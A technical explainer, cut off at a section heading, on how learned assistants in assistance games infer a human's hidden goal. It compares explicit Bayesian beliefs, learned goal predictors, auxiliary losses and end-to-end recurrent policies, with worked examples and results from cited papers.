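# Explicit Goal Beliefs versus End-to-End Recurrent Policies in Learned Assistants

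## The assistant's problem and the designs compared

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that the reward depends on. A kitchen robot faces this problem when it watches someone lay out ingredients, as does a program that helps a human player build a house in Minecraft. The assistant has to work out the goal from the person's actions early enough for its help to be useful.

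People who build such assistants with deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and error on a reward signal) have two main options. They can give the assistant a component that outputs a probability distribution over possible goals and use that distribution to guide its actions. Or they can train a network with a memory on reward alone, hoping that it learns to make the same inference within its memory. Several working systems fall between these two designs. The comparison is easy to muddle, mostly because an "explicit" goal belief can mean at least three different things.

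### The game in symbols

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human H and a robot R, which is the assistant. The game has a set of states $s$, a set of actions for each player ($a^H$ and $a^R$), a set $\Theta$ of possible goals $\theta$, a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A random draw from a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ determines the first state and the goal. Both players know this distribution, so the assistant starts with a prior over goals, but only the human sees the actual goal. At every step, both players act and observe each other's action, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$.

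The assistant has to choose its actions from the history,

$$h_t = (s_1, a^H_1, a^R_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a^H_{t-1}, a^R_{t-1}, s_t).$$

In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, its policy is $\pi_R(a^R_t \mid h_t)$, while the human's is $\pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$. The goal appears in the human's policy and not in the assistant's. Both players want the same quantity to be large, the expected discounted sum of shared rewards:

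$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

A full solution would tune the human's and the assistant's policies to each other. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the human in this game has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal, because an assistant that understands the goal is more helpful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who does the task as efficiently as possible can be a worse partner than one who gives up a little reward to make the goal clear.

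Designers do not get to choose how people behave, though, and most training work takes a shortcut: it fixes a human model $\pi_H$ and looks only for the assistant's best response to it. What remains is a problem for a single agent. Its state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, of which the assistant sees only the first half, and the human becomes part of the environment:

$$P(s', \theta \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

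A problem in which an agent sees only part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and Laidlaw and colleagues call the assistant's problem the assistance POMDP. Its Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, given the prior and the human model. All the designs below are attempts to approximate that policy. "Optimal" always means optimal for the human model in use, so a policy that is optimal in this sense may not be optimal with real people if they behave differently from the model.

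### The belief and a two-goal example

The assistant's belief $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability of each goal given the history so far. When the human acts, Bayes' rule says how the belief should change:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')\; b_t(\theta')}.$$

The new probability of a goal is proportional to the old probability times the human model's probability of the human's action. The assistant's own action drops out because the assistant chose it without knowing $\theta$, and the state transition drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$ once both actions are known. The assistant therefore learns about the goal only through the human model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant can act on the current state and its belief about the goal alone.

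Suppose there are two goals, A and B, each with probability 0.5. The human steps toward A with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and with probability 0.3 if it is B. After one step toward A, the belief in A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73,$$

and after a second such step it is $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) \approx 0.88$.

Now suppose the assistant has one chance to help with A. The reward is +1 for helping if A is the goal, −3 for helping if it is not, and 0 for waiting. If the assistant believes A is the goal with probability $p$, the expected reward for helping is $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. After one step the expected reward is −0.09, so the assistant should wait, even though A is clearly the more likely goal. After two steps it is +0.51, so the assistant should help if the chance ends there.

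Waiting after the first step is worth more than its immediate payoff of 0. The human's next step goes toward A with probability 0.66, and the assistant can then help for an expected +0.51, so waiting has an expected value of about +0.34. A Bayes-optimal policy counts this gain because it compares actions by the beliefs they may lead to as well as by their immediate payoffs. By the same reasoning, a third observation would be worth having if the assistant could wait that long.

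The example also shows that an assistant may need to remember only one number. The belief, written as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's), starts at 0, rises by 0.98 with every step toward A and falls by 1.25 with every step away. Helping is worthwhile once the total passes 1.10. A network that kept this running total in memory and acted on the threshold would behave exactly like an assistant that computed Bayes' rule, even though it stored no explicit probability. The argument for leaving the inference to training is that a network might learn to do this.

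### PPO and the LSTM

The standard way to attempt this is to train a recurrent network with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy through many simulated episodes and compares the return that followed each action with the return that a second network predicted. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move those probabilities. PPO is model-free, meaning that it does not plan by predicting what the environment or the human will do next. In the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, each training episode starts with a random goal house, the fixed human model supplies the human's actions, and the policy in training supplies the assistant's.

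An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network layer that carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next. At each step, learned gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much of the old list the layer keeps, how much of the new observation it adds, and how much of the result it passes to the rest of the network. An LSTM can easily store the running total in the two-goal example, but PPO has to learn to keep that total from returns alone, and the returns are noisy. For example, helping at a belief of 0.88 is the right decision but still loses 3 points about one time in eight.

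### Four designs

The most literal design computes the belief by Bayes' rule and passes it to a planner. It needs a human model that can assign a probability to any action under any goal. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows with its value to the human: $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta))$. Here $Q$ is the expected return from taking the action when the goal is $\theta$, and a larger $\beta$ represents a more reliably rational human. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use this model for a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. After updating its belief, the robot picks the action with the highest expected value under it. They compute this value as if all doubt about the goal will vanish after the current step. This is usually too optimistic, but exact planning over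 beliefs is intractable, and they prove that the approximation gives the right answer in a class of games where one human action can reveal the goal.

Their example also shows how much the robot's inference depends on its model of the human. At one point the person can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side fits an efficient plan for the shape the person wants, while both placements fit the rival shape. A fully rational human therefore places the block on the side with probability 1 under the true goal and ½ under the rival, so a robot that starts with belief $b$ in the true goal ends with $2b/(1+b)$. A starting belief of 0.25 rises to only 0.40, however large $\beta$ is, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape whatever the person does. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly but to a poor model of the human, so Lazarski and Fisac propose modeling a person who anticipates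 how the robot will interpret each action.

Exact updating also becomes impractical when there are many goals. The Minecraft game has on the order of $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for a program to store a probability for each. The second design replaces the calculation with a learned goal predictor, whose output feeds a policy or a planner. The training program draws the goal for each episode, so it can use it as the training label. It adjusts the network to lower $-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t)$, the penalty for giving the true goal a low probability. Over many episodes, the average penalty is lowest when the predictor outputs the true posterior. Training needs only samples of goals and behaviour, so nobody has to write down the prior or evaluate the human model's probabilities.

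AssistanceZero, the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, belongs here. One recurrent network reads the history and has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future return, a prediction of the human's next action and a prediction of the goal. The goal prediction is a separate distribution over block types for each location in the grid, which keeps it to a manageable size. A tree search then tries out sequences of actions in simulation. It samples the human's moves from the action prediction and scores each imagined step by its expected reward under the predicted goal,

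$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history with the new actions and state added. The policy output, in turn, learns to imitate the choices of the search.

Other systems skip the search and give the prediction directly to a policy, so the form of the prediction matters a good deal. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, list several choices: the predicted goal itself, the network layer just before it (which may hold more information about uncertainty), or the mean and variance of a learned distribution. In the two-goal example, a policy that received only the most likely goal would go wrong, because it would receive "A" after the first step and help at an expected loss of 0.09. Some designers also block the reward signal from changing the predictor, so that the two training objectives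 do not push its weights in different directions.

In the third design, a single network has a policy output and a goal-predicting output that share most of their layers. Training minimizes a combined loss, $L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda L_{\text{goal}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the goal-prediction term. The policy never receives the predicted distribution. Layers that predict the goal well may also be good for choosing actions, and goal labels may train them faster than rewards can. As with any goal predictor, predicting the goal in full can mean learning details that never change what the assistant should do. A system that passes the layer before the prediction to its policy, and also trains that layer on the reward signal, could reasonably be classified under either this design or the previous one.

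The end-to-end recurrent policy is trained without goal labels. It updates its memory $m_t$ with each new state and pair of actions, and it outputs a distribution over actions given $s_t$ and $m_t$. PPO or a similar method trains the whole policy on reward. Goals still influence the weights, because the reward in simulation depends on $\theta$, but no loss term trains the policy to predict $\theta$. The argument for this design is that it optimizes only what the designer wants. Beck and colleagues note that training the adaptive part of an agent on any other objective may reduce its return, but also that recurrent policies are hard to train with reinforcement learning and that extra supervision can make training more stable and efficient. Laidlaw and colleagues' recurrent PPO assistant gave no help in Minecraft. They suspect this was because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act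 on the prediction at the same time, from one very noisy signal.

### Three senses of "explicit"

An explicit goal belief might mean that the true goal is a training target, with a loss that compares the network's output with $\theta$. It might mean that the part of the system that picks actions receives a belief as input. Or it might mean that the assistant uses a belief at deployment, while working with a person, so that changing the belief would change what it does. The four designs differ on all three.

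| Design | True goal as training target | Belief as input to the policy or planner | Belief consulted at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with a planner | No; the belief comes from the prior and the human model | Yes | Yes |
| Learned goal predictor feeding a policy or planner | Yes | Yes | Usually; not if the designer removes the planner and keeps a policy that reads only the history |
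| Shared network with an auxiliary goal loss | Yes | No; the policy reads shared features | No; deleting the goal output would change no action |
| End-to-end recurrent policy | No | No | No explicit belief exists, though the memory may hold an implicit one |

AssistanceZero is an example of the exception in the second row. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it with the search switched off, so that the policy output chose every action directly from the history, and the assistant did about as well as before. The goal prediction had guided the search during training, but the assistant did not use it at deployment. If AssistanceZero beats PPO, that therefore doesn't show that an assistant needs to consult a belief while it works, because the belief may help only by producing good examples to learn from. The test also doesn't show that the policy managed without knowledge of the goal, because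 the policy and the goal prediction share a network, and the shared layers may carry much the same information as the prediction.

An architecture diagram can also suggest that a policy uses a belief when it doesn't. The policy may have learned to ignore the belief it receives as input, for instance because the predictor was poor early in training. To test this, an experimenter has to change the belief, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes. The equivalent experiment is harder for an end-to-end policy, because someone first has to find the belief in the memory, if the memory contains one.

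### What the assistant gets to see

Much of the relevant evidence comes from meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The two problems are formally close because each has a hidden part of the state, which is the task's identity in meta-RL and the goal in assistance. The same designs appear in both. The end-to-end design in meta-RL is RL², a recurrent policy that adapts entirely within its memory.

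The evidence is different, however, because a deployed assistant usually doesn't observe its rewards. In the standard setting that Beck and colleagues describe, the agent observes its rewards both in training and at test time, and RL² takes the previous reward as an input at every step. Such an agent could settle the two-goal problem by helping once, since a payoff of +1 means A and −3 means B. Without that reward, an assistant has to judge from what the human does next whether its help was welcome. In Minecraft, where a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, an agent that saw its rewards could place blocks at random and keep the ones that earned +1. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant had to learn from corrections instead. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

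Theoretical work on assistance makes the same assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only the human's actions. Some variants of meta-RL also have no rewards at test time, but in the fully reward-free variant that Beck and colleagues describe, the tasks differ only in how the environment responds to actions. In an assistance POMDP, the rewards differ from goal to goal, and the assistant can see that difference only through the human's behaviour.

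This limits how far meta-RL results apply to assistants. A recurrent policy that learns to track its task from a stream of rewards gets direct evidence about the quantity it is trying to increase. An assistant has to infer that quantity through a model of a person, learned or assumed, and if the model is wrong, the assistant receives no reward during the episode to correct it.

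## Theory: what an optimal assistant must remember about the goal

If the human model is fixed, an assistant loses nothing by discarding its history, as long as it keeps the current state and its belief about the goal. In theory, a recurrent network trained only on reward could learn to keep the same information, or at least the part that affects its actions, but the argument for this depends on several conditions that training may not meet.

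### Why the state and the belief are enough

Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues with the reduction to an assistance POMDP. A short derivation shows why the belief can replace the history in that problem.

Suppose the assistant has seen some history and has to choose an action. It first needs to know how likely each human action is, and it gets this by averaging the human model over its belief:

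$$P(a^H \mid s, b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

It also needs the expected reward, which is another average over the belief, and the belief $b'$ that it will hold after seeing $a^H$, which Bayes' rule computes from $b$, $s$ and $a^H$. No other part of the history enters any of these calculations. On the last step of an episode, the best action therefore depends only on the state and the belief. One step earlier, the assistant also has to count the value of the state and belief it will reach, but it can compute those from the current ones. Working backwards in this way gives

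$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \sum_{a^H} P(a^H \mid s,b)\Big[\sum_\theta b'(\theta) R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $V$ is the highest expected return from that point on (in an episode of fixed length, the number of steps left counts as part of $s$). Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

The derivation requires the human's action to depend only on $s$ and $\theta$. This condition fails when a person is still learning what they like, because their actions also depend on what they have tried so far. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) covers one such case, in which the human repeatedly chooses among options and learns their rewards from experience. Recurrent assistants trained with the correct model of the human's learning helped most of the simulated learners. Assistants trained as if the human already knew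 the rewards and only made random errors could leave the human worse off than having no assistant. The state-and-belief result still holds for such people if the belief covers both the goal and what the person has learned.

### The belief as part of the state

Adding the belief to the state makes the decision problem fully observed, because the assistant always knows its own belief. The resulting problem over pairs $(s,b)$ is known as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its reward includes no bonus for curiosity and no penalty for uncertainty, so an optimal assistant seeks information only when it expects the information to improve its later actions enough to make up for any reward lost in getting it.

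Suppose a person wants tea with milk, tea with lemon or coffee with milk. The assistant can fetch a teapot or a coffee pot, and it receives a reward of 1 for the right pot and 0 for the wrong one. If its beliefs in the three drinks are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, asking "milk or lemon?" would not help, because the assistant would fetch the teapot after either answer. "Lemon" would make tea certain, and "milk" would leave tea twice as likely as coffee. If the beliefs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of tea is still 0.7, but the question becomes useful. "Milk" would now make coffee three times as likely as tea, so the assistant would fetch the coffee pot instead. Asking raises the chance of fetching the right pot from 0.7 to 0.9, so a Bayes-optimal assistant would ask if the penalty for asking were less than 0.2.

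Lazarski and Fisac use an approximation that assumes all uncertainty disappears after the current step. This removes this reason to ask, because an assistant that expects to know the goal by the next step, whatever it does now, assigns no extra value to an action for revealing it.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Solving the equation for $V$ means finding a value for every belief the assistant might hold. With five human actions per step and an episode of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of human actions, and each could lead to a different belief. Real tasks are much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, for example, has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

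Optimizing the human's policy as well makes the problem even harder. One can treat the pair as a single coordinator who gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, the coordinator has about 9.8 million rules to choose from at every step. In general, the number of actions in the combined problem grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. To reduce this difficulty, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows the goal to derive an update that needs less computation. Lazarski and Fisac judge that even with an exponential reduction in computation of this kind, planning over beliefs remains too slow to do while a person waits.

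### How training on reward can lead to Bayesian behaviour

If training can find a policy that behaves like the equation's solution, an assistant does not have to solve the equation itself. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training a network with memory on many tasks should move it toward such a policy. They begin with prediction, where the argument is easiest to follow.

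Each training episode draws a task $\theta$ from the prior and then generates observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ under that task. The network never sees $\theta$, and its loss depends only on the observations. Even so, the posterior is already in the data. Of 1,000 simulated episodes of the two-goal example, about 550 would open with a step toward A, and A would be the goal in 400 of those, which is the 73% that Bayes' rule gives. A network penalized by $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the next observation does best, on average, by matching such frequencies. Its best possible prediction is

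$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything seen before time $t$. This is exactly what a Bayesian predictor would output. The network makes the prediction in one pass, with no posterior calculation written into its code, because training has fitted the results of that calculation in advance.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads after $t$ tosses is $(n_H + 1)/(t + 2)$, where $n_H$ is the number of heads so far. Only the counts matter, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave the predictor in the same state. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM with 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted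 its memory along its two main directions of variation. The plot closely resembled the grid of counts, although the network had not been explicitly trained to count.

The argument extends from prediction to action. The assistant's training objective, $J$, is the return averaged over goals drawn from the prior, and the policy's only input is the history. To maximize $J$, the policy must choose, after every history it can reach, an action with the highest expected future return given that history, as the Bayes-optimal policy does. Ortega and colleagues describe a version that learns the values of actions while gradually shifting from random choices to the best ones, and they note that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, would also work. Their agent can determine its reward from the interaction. An assistant usually cannot, but the argument still holds because only the training algorithm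 has to know the reward.

An assistant trained on reward makes better use of its posterior over goals than one trained by imitation. Ortega and colleagues also describe a network trained to imitate an expert who knows the task in each episode. The best such network picks each action with the probability that the expert would choose it, a strategy called Thompson sampling. If tea has probability 0.7, this assistant fetches the teapot 70% of the time and the coffee pot otherwise, so it brings the right pot 58% of the time. A Bayes-optimal assistant trained on reward learns the same posterior but always fetches the teapot, so it is right 70% of the time. The imitator also never learns to ask what the person wants, because an expert who knows the goal has no reason to ask.

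### What the memory can leave out

An optimal network does not need to store the full belief in its memory, although the optimal policy depends on that belief. Two histories can share one memory state whenever the same actions are optimal after both for every possible continuation, even if the histories lead to very different beliefs.

If the assistant in the tea example has to fetch a pot immediately, it only needs to remember that tea has probability 0.7. It can merge the belief (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) with the belief (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) without losing reward. If it will first see whether the person takes out milk or a lemon, it has to keep the two beliefs separate, because after seeing milk it should fetch the teapot under the first belief and the coffee pot under the second. So the fact that two beliefs call for the same action now is not enough to justify merging them.

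The block-building example of Lazarski and Fisac shows how little a policy may need to remember. After the person places the first block, the robot can put the second on top or at the side whatever it believes about the goal, because both moves fit both shapes. The robot must still remember its belief through this step, because the belief affects its final move. But if the robot assumes that the person is fully rational and acting alone, its behaviour depends only on whether its starting belief in the shape that requires a side block is above or below one third. Below one third, the robot completes the other shape whatever the person does, and above one third it follows the person's next move. One bit of memory would therefore reproduce this robot's behaviour exactly, although its belief can take any value between 0 and 1.

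Mergers are probably possible in the Minecraft game too. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires specific information. An assistant that left decorating to the person could forget most of what it might have inferred about the decorations.

Ortega and colleagues note that the training objective does not enforce the smallest sufficient memory. In practice, networks often keep distinctions they don't need, and training runs with different random seeds can arrive at different internal states. The theory therefore gives a minimum for what an optimal network must remember, but no maximum. A policy may be optimal even if a probe fails to recover the full posterior, and it may not need everything a probe does recover.

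### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The history contains both players' actions, but the terms for the assistant's own actions cancel in Bayes' rule because it chose them without knowing $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues express this by treating the agent's past actions as interventions, which are events the agent imposed on the world and from which it should infer nothing about their causes.

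An assistant trained by imitation can mistake its own actions for evidence about the goal. Suppose a network learns from recordings of a helper who always knew which drink the person wanted. In the recordings, the helper fetches a teapot only when the person wants tea, so the network can learn to treat a fetched teapot as proof that the person wants tea. At deployment, it fetches the teapot when it gives tea a probability of 0.7, then sees that action in its history and continues as if tea were certain. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent's own policy choose the actions during training, even when an expert supplies the targets. Reinforcement learning does the same by default, as long as the policy doesn't receive the goal.

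The assistant's actions still matter as context. When a Minecraft player breaks a block that the assistant has just placed, the action is informative because it corrects the assistant. A memory of the human's actions without the situations in which they occurred would lose this kind of evidence.

### Where the guarantee stops

All of this describes the policy that is optimal for the training objective, which training may not reach. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that it does. Success depends on the network's capacity and built-in biases, the optimizer and the smoothness of the loss. It also depends on the task, because when few histories can share a memory state, the number of cases the network has to tell apart may grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Learning to act adds a difficulty that learning to predict doesn't have, because the training data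 come from the agent's own current policy, which is bad early in training. A Minecraft assistant that hasn't yet learned to infer the goal places mostly wrong blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why an assistant trained with PPO learned to build little or nothing.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument experimentally in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* and also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training dynamics. Training therefore does not systematically push an agent away from Bayes-optimal behaviour once it gets there, but this does not guarantee that an agent starting from random weights will get there. Recurrent assistants in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* helped but fell short of the best possible reward, which the paper attributes to approximate optimization of the policy.

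A network that reaches the optimum is optimal on average over its training histories. Ortega and colleagues warn that its behaviour on other histories depends on how well it generalizes, especially when episodes are longer than those in training. An explicit Bayes update has an advantage here because it applies the same rule at step 500 as at step 5. A learned goal predictor lacks this advantage because it is also a trained network.

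The optimum also depends on the prior and the human model. For prediction, if the true goal had probability $P(\theta^*)$ in training, the ideal predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the goal from the start by at most $-\log P(\theta^*)$. For a goal that appears in one training episode in 1,000, this limit is about 6.9, however long the episode lasts. If a goal never appears in training, there is no limit. The bound assumes that the person behaves as the human model predicts.

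Even with the right model, an assistant can make good predictions without identifying the goal. Ortega and colleagues note that the posterior over $\theta$ need not converge to the truth, even though the predictions do. If two goals lead a person to act identically but call for different help, the assistant can predict the person perfectly and still not know which help to give. More observation of the same kind will not resolve this uncertainty.

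A Bayes-optimal assistant may also be less cautious than its designer would like. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) that such an agent is risk-neutral, meaning it compares options by their average payoff and ignores how much the payoff varies. It is indifferent between a box of marbles that is certain to pay nothing and one that is equally likely to win or lose a point. They contrast it with an agent that values an option at its mean payoff minus the payoff's variance. In the two-goal example, that rule would raise the belief needed for helping from 0.75 to about 0.95.

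The agent is also ambiguity-neutral, so it treats unknown probabilities as if it knew them. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of a box in which some marbles have undisclosed payoffs. A Bayesian agent assigns those payoffs a prior, say an equal chance of −1, 0 and +1, and then values the box like any other. An ambiguity-averse agent considers several priors and judges the box by the worst of them. An assistant needs similar caution when it meets a person whose goal resembles nothing in its training. An explicit posterior doesn't provide this caution, because its probabilities add up to one over the goals it contains, so it can assign high probability to one of them even when the person wants none of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent with access to an ensemble of models that tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, so that it learns from experience how to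 act when they do.

### When the person adapts to the assistant

People change how they act once they know how an assistant will respond, which can change what an action means. In the block example, a block on the side is weak evidence of the goal because it fits both shapes. But suppose people who want one shape always place the block on top to avoid confusion. Then, whatever the robot believed before, it can be certain that a person who places the block on the side wants the other shape. So the robot can't interpret an action without knowing what the person would have done under every other goal.

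Lazarski and Fisac stress that the belief update depends on the human's whole policy. That policy may in turn depend on the robot's belief, since a person has less reason to signal a goal that the robot has already inferred. The belief is still a sufficient statistic if the robot knows the human's policy, but each player's best policy depends on the other's. Lazarski and Fisac stop this circular reasoning after one round. They start with a person who acts alone, work out how a simple robot would interpret that person, model a second person who anticipates that robot, and build a robot that interprets the second person. In the class of games they study, this single round gives an optimal pair of policies.

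Critics have argued that such robots are more sensitive to a wrong guess about whether people act to inform them. Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even when the guess is wrong, the robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. The two positions are compatible, because a robot that responds more strongly to every cue gives people more influence but also makes larger errors when someone did not mean an action as a cue.

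End-to-end training has a form of the same problem. A recurrent policy trained against a fixed human model learns one way to interpret the human's actions and stores it in its weights. If people then adapt to the assistant, that interpretation becomes outdated, and the assistant has no separate human model that a designer could replace. If the assistant and a simulated human are trained together, the assistant's decision problem changes whenever the simulated human does.

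Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid some of this in their repeated games by optimizing over assistant policies alone. They represent a policy as a set of pairs, each a human action and the assistant's reply, and define the value of such a set for every possible human preference. Choosing good policies from round to round then becomes online submodular maximization, a known problem in which each addition to a set is worth less the more the set already contains. A good policy can serve the person's goal without storing a probability for it.

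## Experiments with belief networks trained on the hidden task

A recurrent policy can in principle learn to track the goal without goal labels, but training may not produce this ability. The program that trains a meta-RL agent chooses the task for each episode, so the information the agent must infer is available during training. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, proposed using this information to train a separate belief network. They compared the resulting agent with one that had an auxiliary loss and with one trained on reward alone.

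### Why goal labels teach the posterior

A network can learn the full posterior over goals from labels that each name only one goal. Among training episodes with the same history $h$, the share with goal $\theta$ is the posterior $p(\theta \mid h)$, as in the count of 1,000 simulated episodes above. Each episode's label is therefore an exact sample from the posterior for that episode's history, and it is available without extra computation, even when the posterior itself cannot be computed.

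For a given history, the average log loss on these samples splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\big[-\log \hat p(\theta \mid h)\big] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how much uncertainty the history leaves, and the network can't change it. The KL divergence measures how far the network's output $\hat p$ is from the posterior. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two are equal, so the posterior gives the lowest possible loss. In the two-goal example, the posterior for A after one step toward A is 0.73. A network that outputs 0.73 has an average loss of 0.59, compared with 0.69 for one that outputs 0.5 and 0.85 for an overconfident one that outputs 0.95.

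The argument also works for old data. Because the assistant's own actions cancel out of Bayes' rule, the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta \mid s_1) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi_H(a^H_k \mid s_k, \theta),$$

which doesn't mention the assistant's policy at all. An episode from an early, clumsy version of the assistant therefore has the same correct posterior as an identical episode from the latest version. Humplik and colleagues derived this for meta-RL, where the evidence includes rewards, and trained their belief network on a replay buffer, a store of past episodes. PPO normally discards old episodes after each update, but a designer could keep them for the belief network alone. The reuse does depend on a fixed human model. If the simulated human is also learning, old episodes teach the assistant to interpret a person who no longer exists.

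Old policies also visit different histories from the current one, and a network of limited size may fit those older histories at the expense of current ones. Humplik and colleagues addressed this with an information bottleneck, a noisy layer with a penalty on how much information passes through it. In a simple search task, a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the belief network's loss on replayed episodes and its loss on fresh ones, and the agent learned faster.

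### The three architectures

All three agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts returns. In the baseline agent, which is essentially RL², the actor and critic each have their own LSTM, and reward is the only training signal.

The belief-network agent adds a third network, which reads the same history and predicts the task. The actor and critic receive the activations of its second-to-last layer, because the output can be very small (a goal location is two coordinates). In early trials, Humplik and colleagues instead passed samples from the predicted posterior, which worked less well.

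The auxiliary-head agent has only the actor and critic networks, so the task-prediction loss acts directly on the layers they use to choose actions and estimate value.

The belief network receives no gradients from the actor or the critic, so reward never changes its weights. Humplik and colleagues give three reasons for blocking these gradients: the network can concentrate on representing the belief, the relative weighting of the two objectives needs no tuning, and the two losses can't produce conflicting gradients for the same weights. However, the belief network can't learn from reward which details of the task matter.

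### What the agents learned

In most of the experiments, the agents trained on 100 tasks and were evaluated on 1,000 held-out tasks. The tasks included slot machines with unknown payout rates, a simulated cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed, and robots searching for a hidden target on a semicircle. In a harder search task, a rolling robot received only random rewards, which became more likely as it approached the target.

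Humplik and colleagues report learning curves but no table of scores, so the ranking of the agents is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. The belief-network agent beat every agent trained without task labels on the cheetah task, the noisy search and two versions of the semicircle. It usually beat the baseline in the simpler experiments too. The exception was the semicircle task with PPO, which they attribute to the lack of replayed data for the belief network, although fresh data was enough on the 20-armed slot machine.

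The hardest test, Numpad, is the most relevant to an assistant that has to piece together a plan. A rolling robot must visit up to four neighbouring tiles on a 3-by-3 grid in a secret order. Tiles light up while the robot follows the order and go dark when it makes a mistake. The robot earns +1 the first time it completes each new part of the sequence. To do well, it must remember the longest correct sequence it has found and its failed attempts to extend that sequence, some of them more than 100 steps old. The agents trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences. During training the robot saw randomly chosen parts of the sequence, which made the movements easier to learn, but in the main evaluation it saw none.

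The separate belief network clearly beat the auxiliary head on Numpad, and it had also done better in the simpler experiments. Humplik and colleagues name no task on which the auxiliary head matched it. The blocked gradients may not explain all of this advantage, because with the default settings the belief network also added an LSTM with 100 units, giving its agent more memory than the auxiliary-head agent had. The larger experiments rest on only three training runs each.

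It is unclear whether all the agents used the belief. Most also had an LSTM in the actor, so the actor could have relied on its own memory instead of the belief network. Some agents had no such memory, so anything they remembered had to come through the belief network. Humplik and colleagues report that these agents could work only if the belief became useful quickly. This is reasonable evidence that a policy can run on a learned belief, but they did not test whether altering the belief in a trained agent changed its actions.

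A belief network does let the designer inspect its beliefs. In one Numpad episode, after the robot had found the first two tiles, the network spread its belief about the third over the neighbours of the second, because it had learned that sequences never jump across the grid.

### What to use as the label

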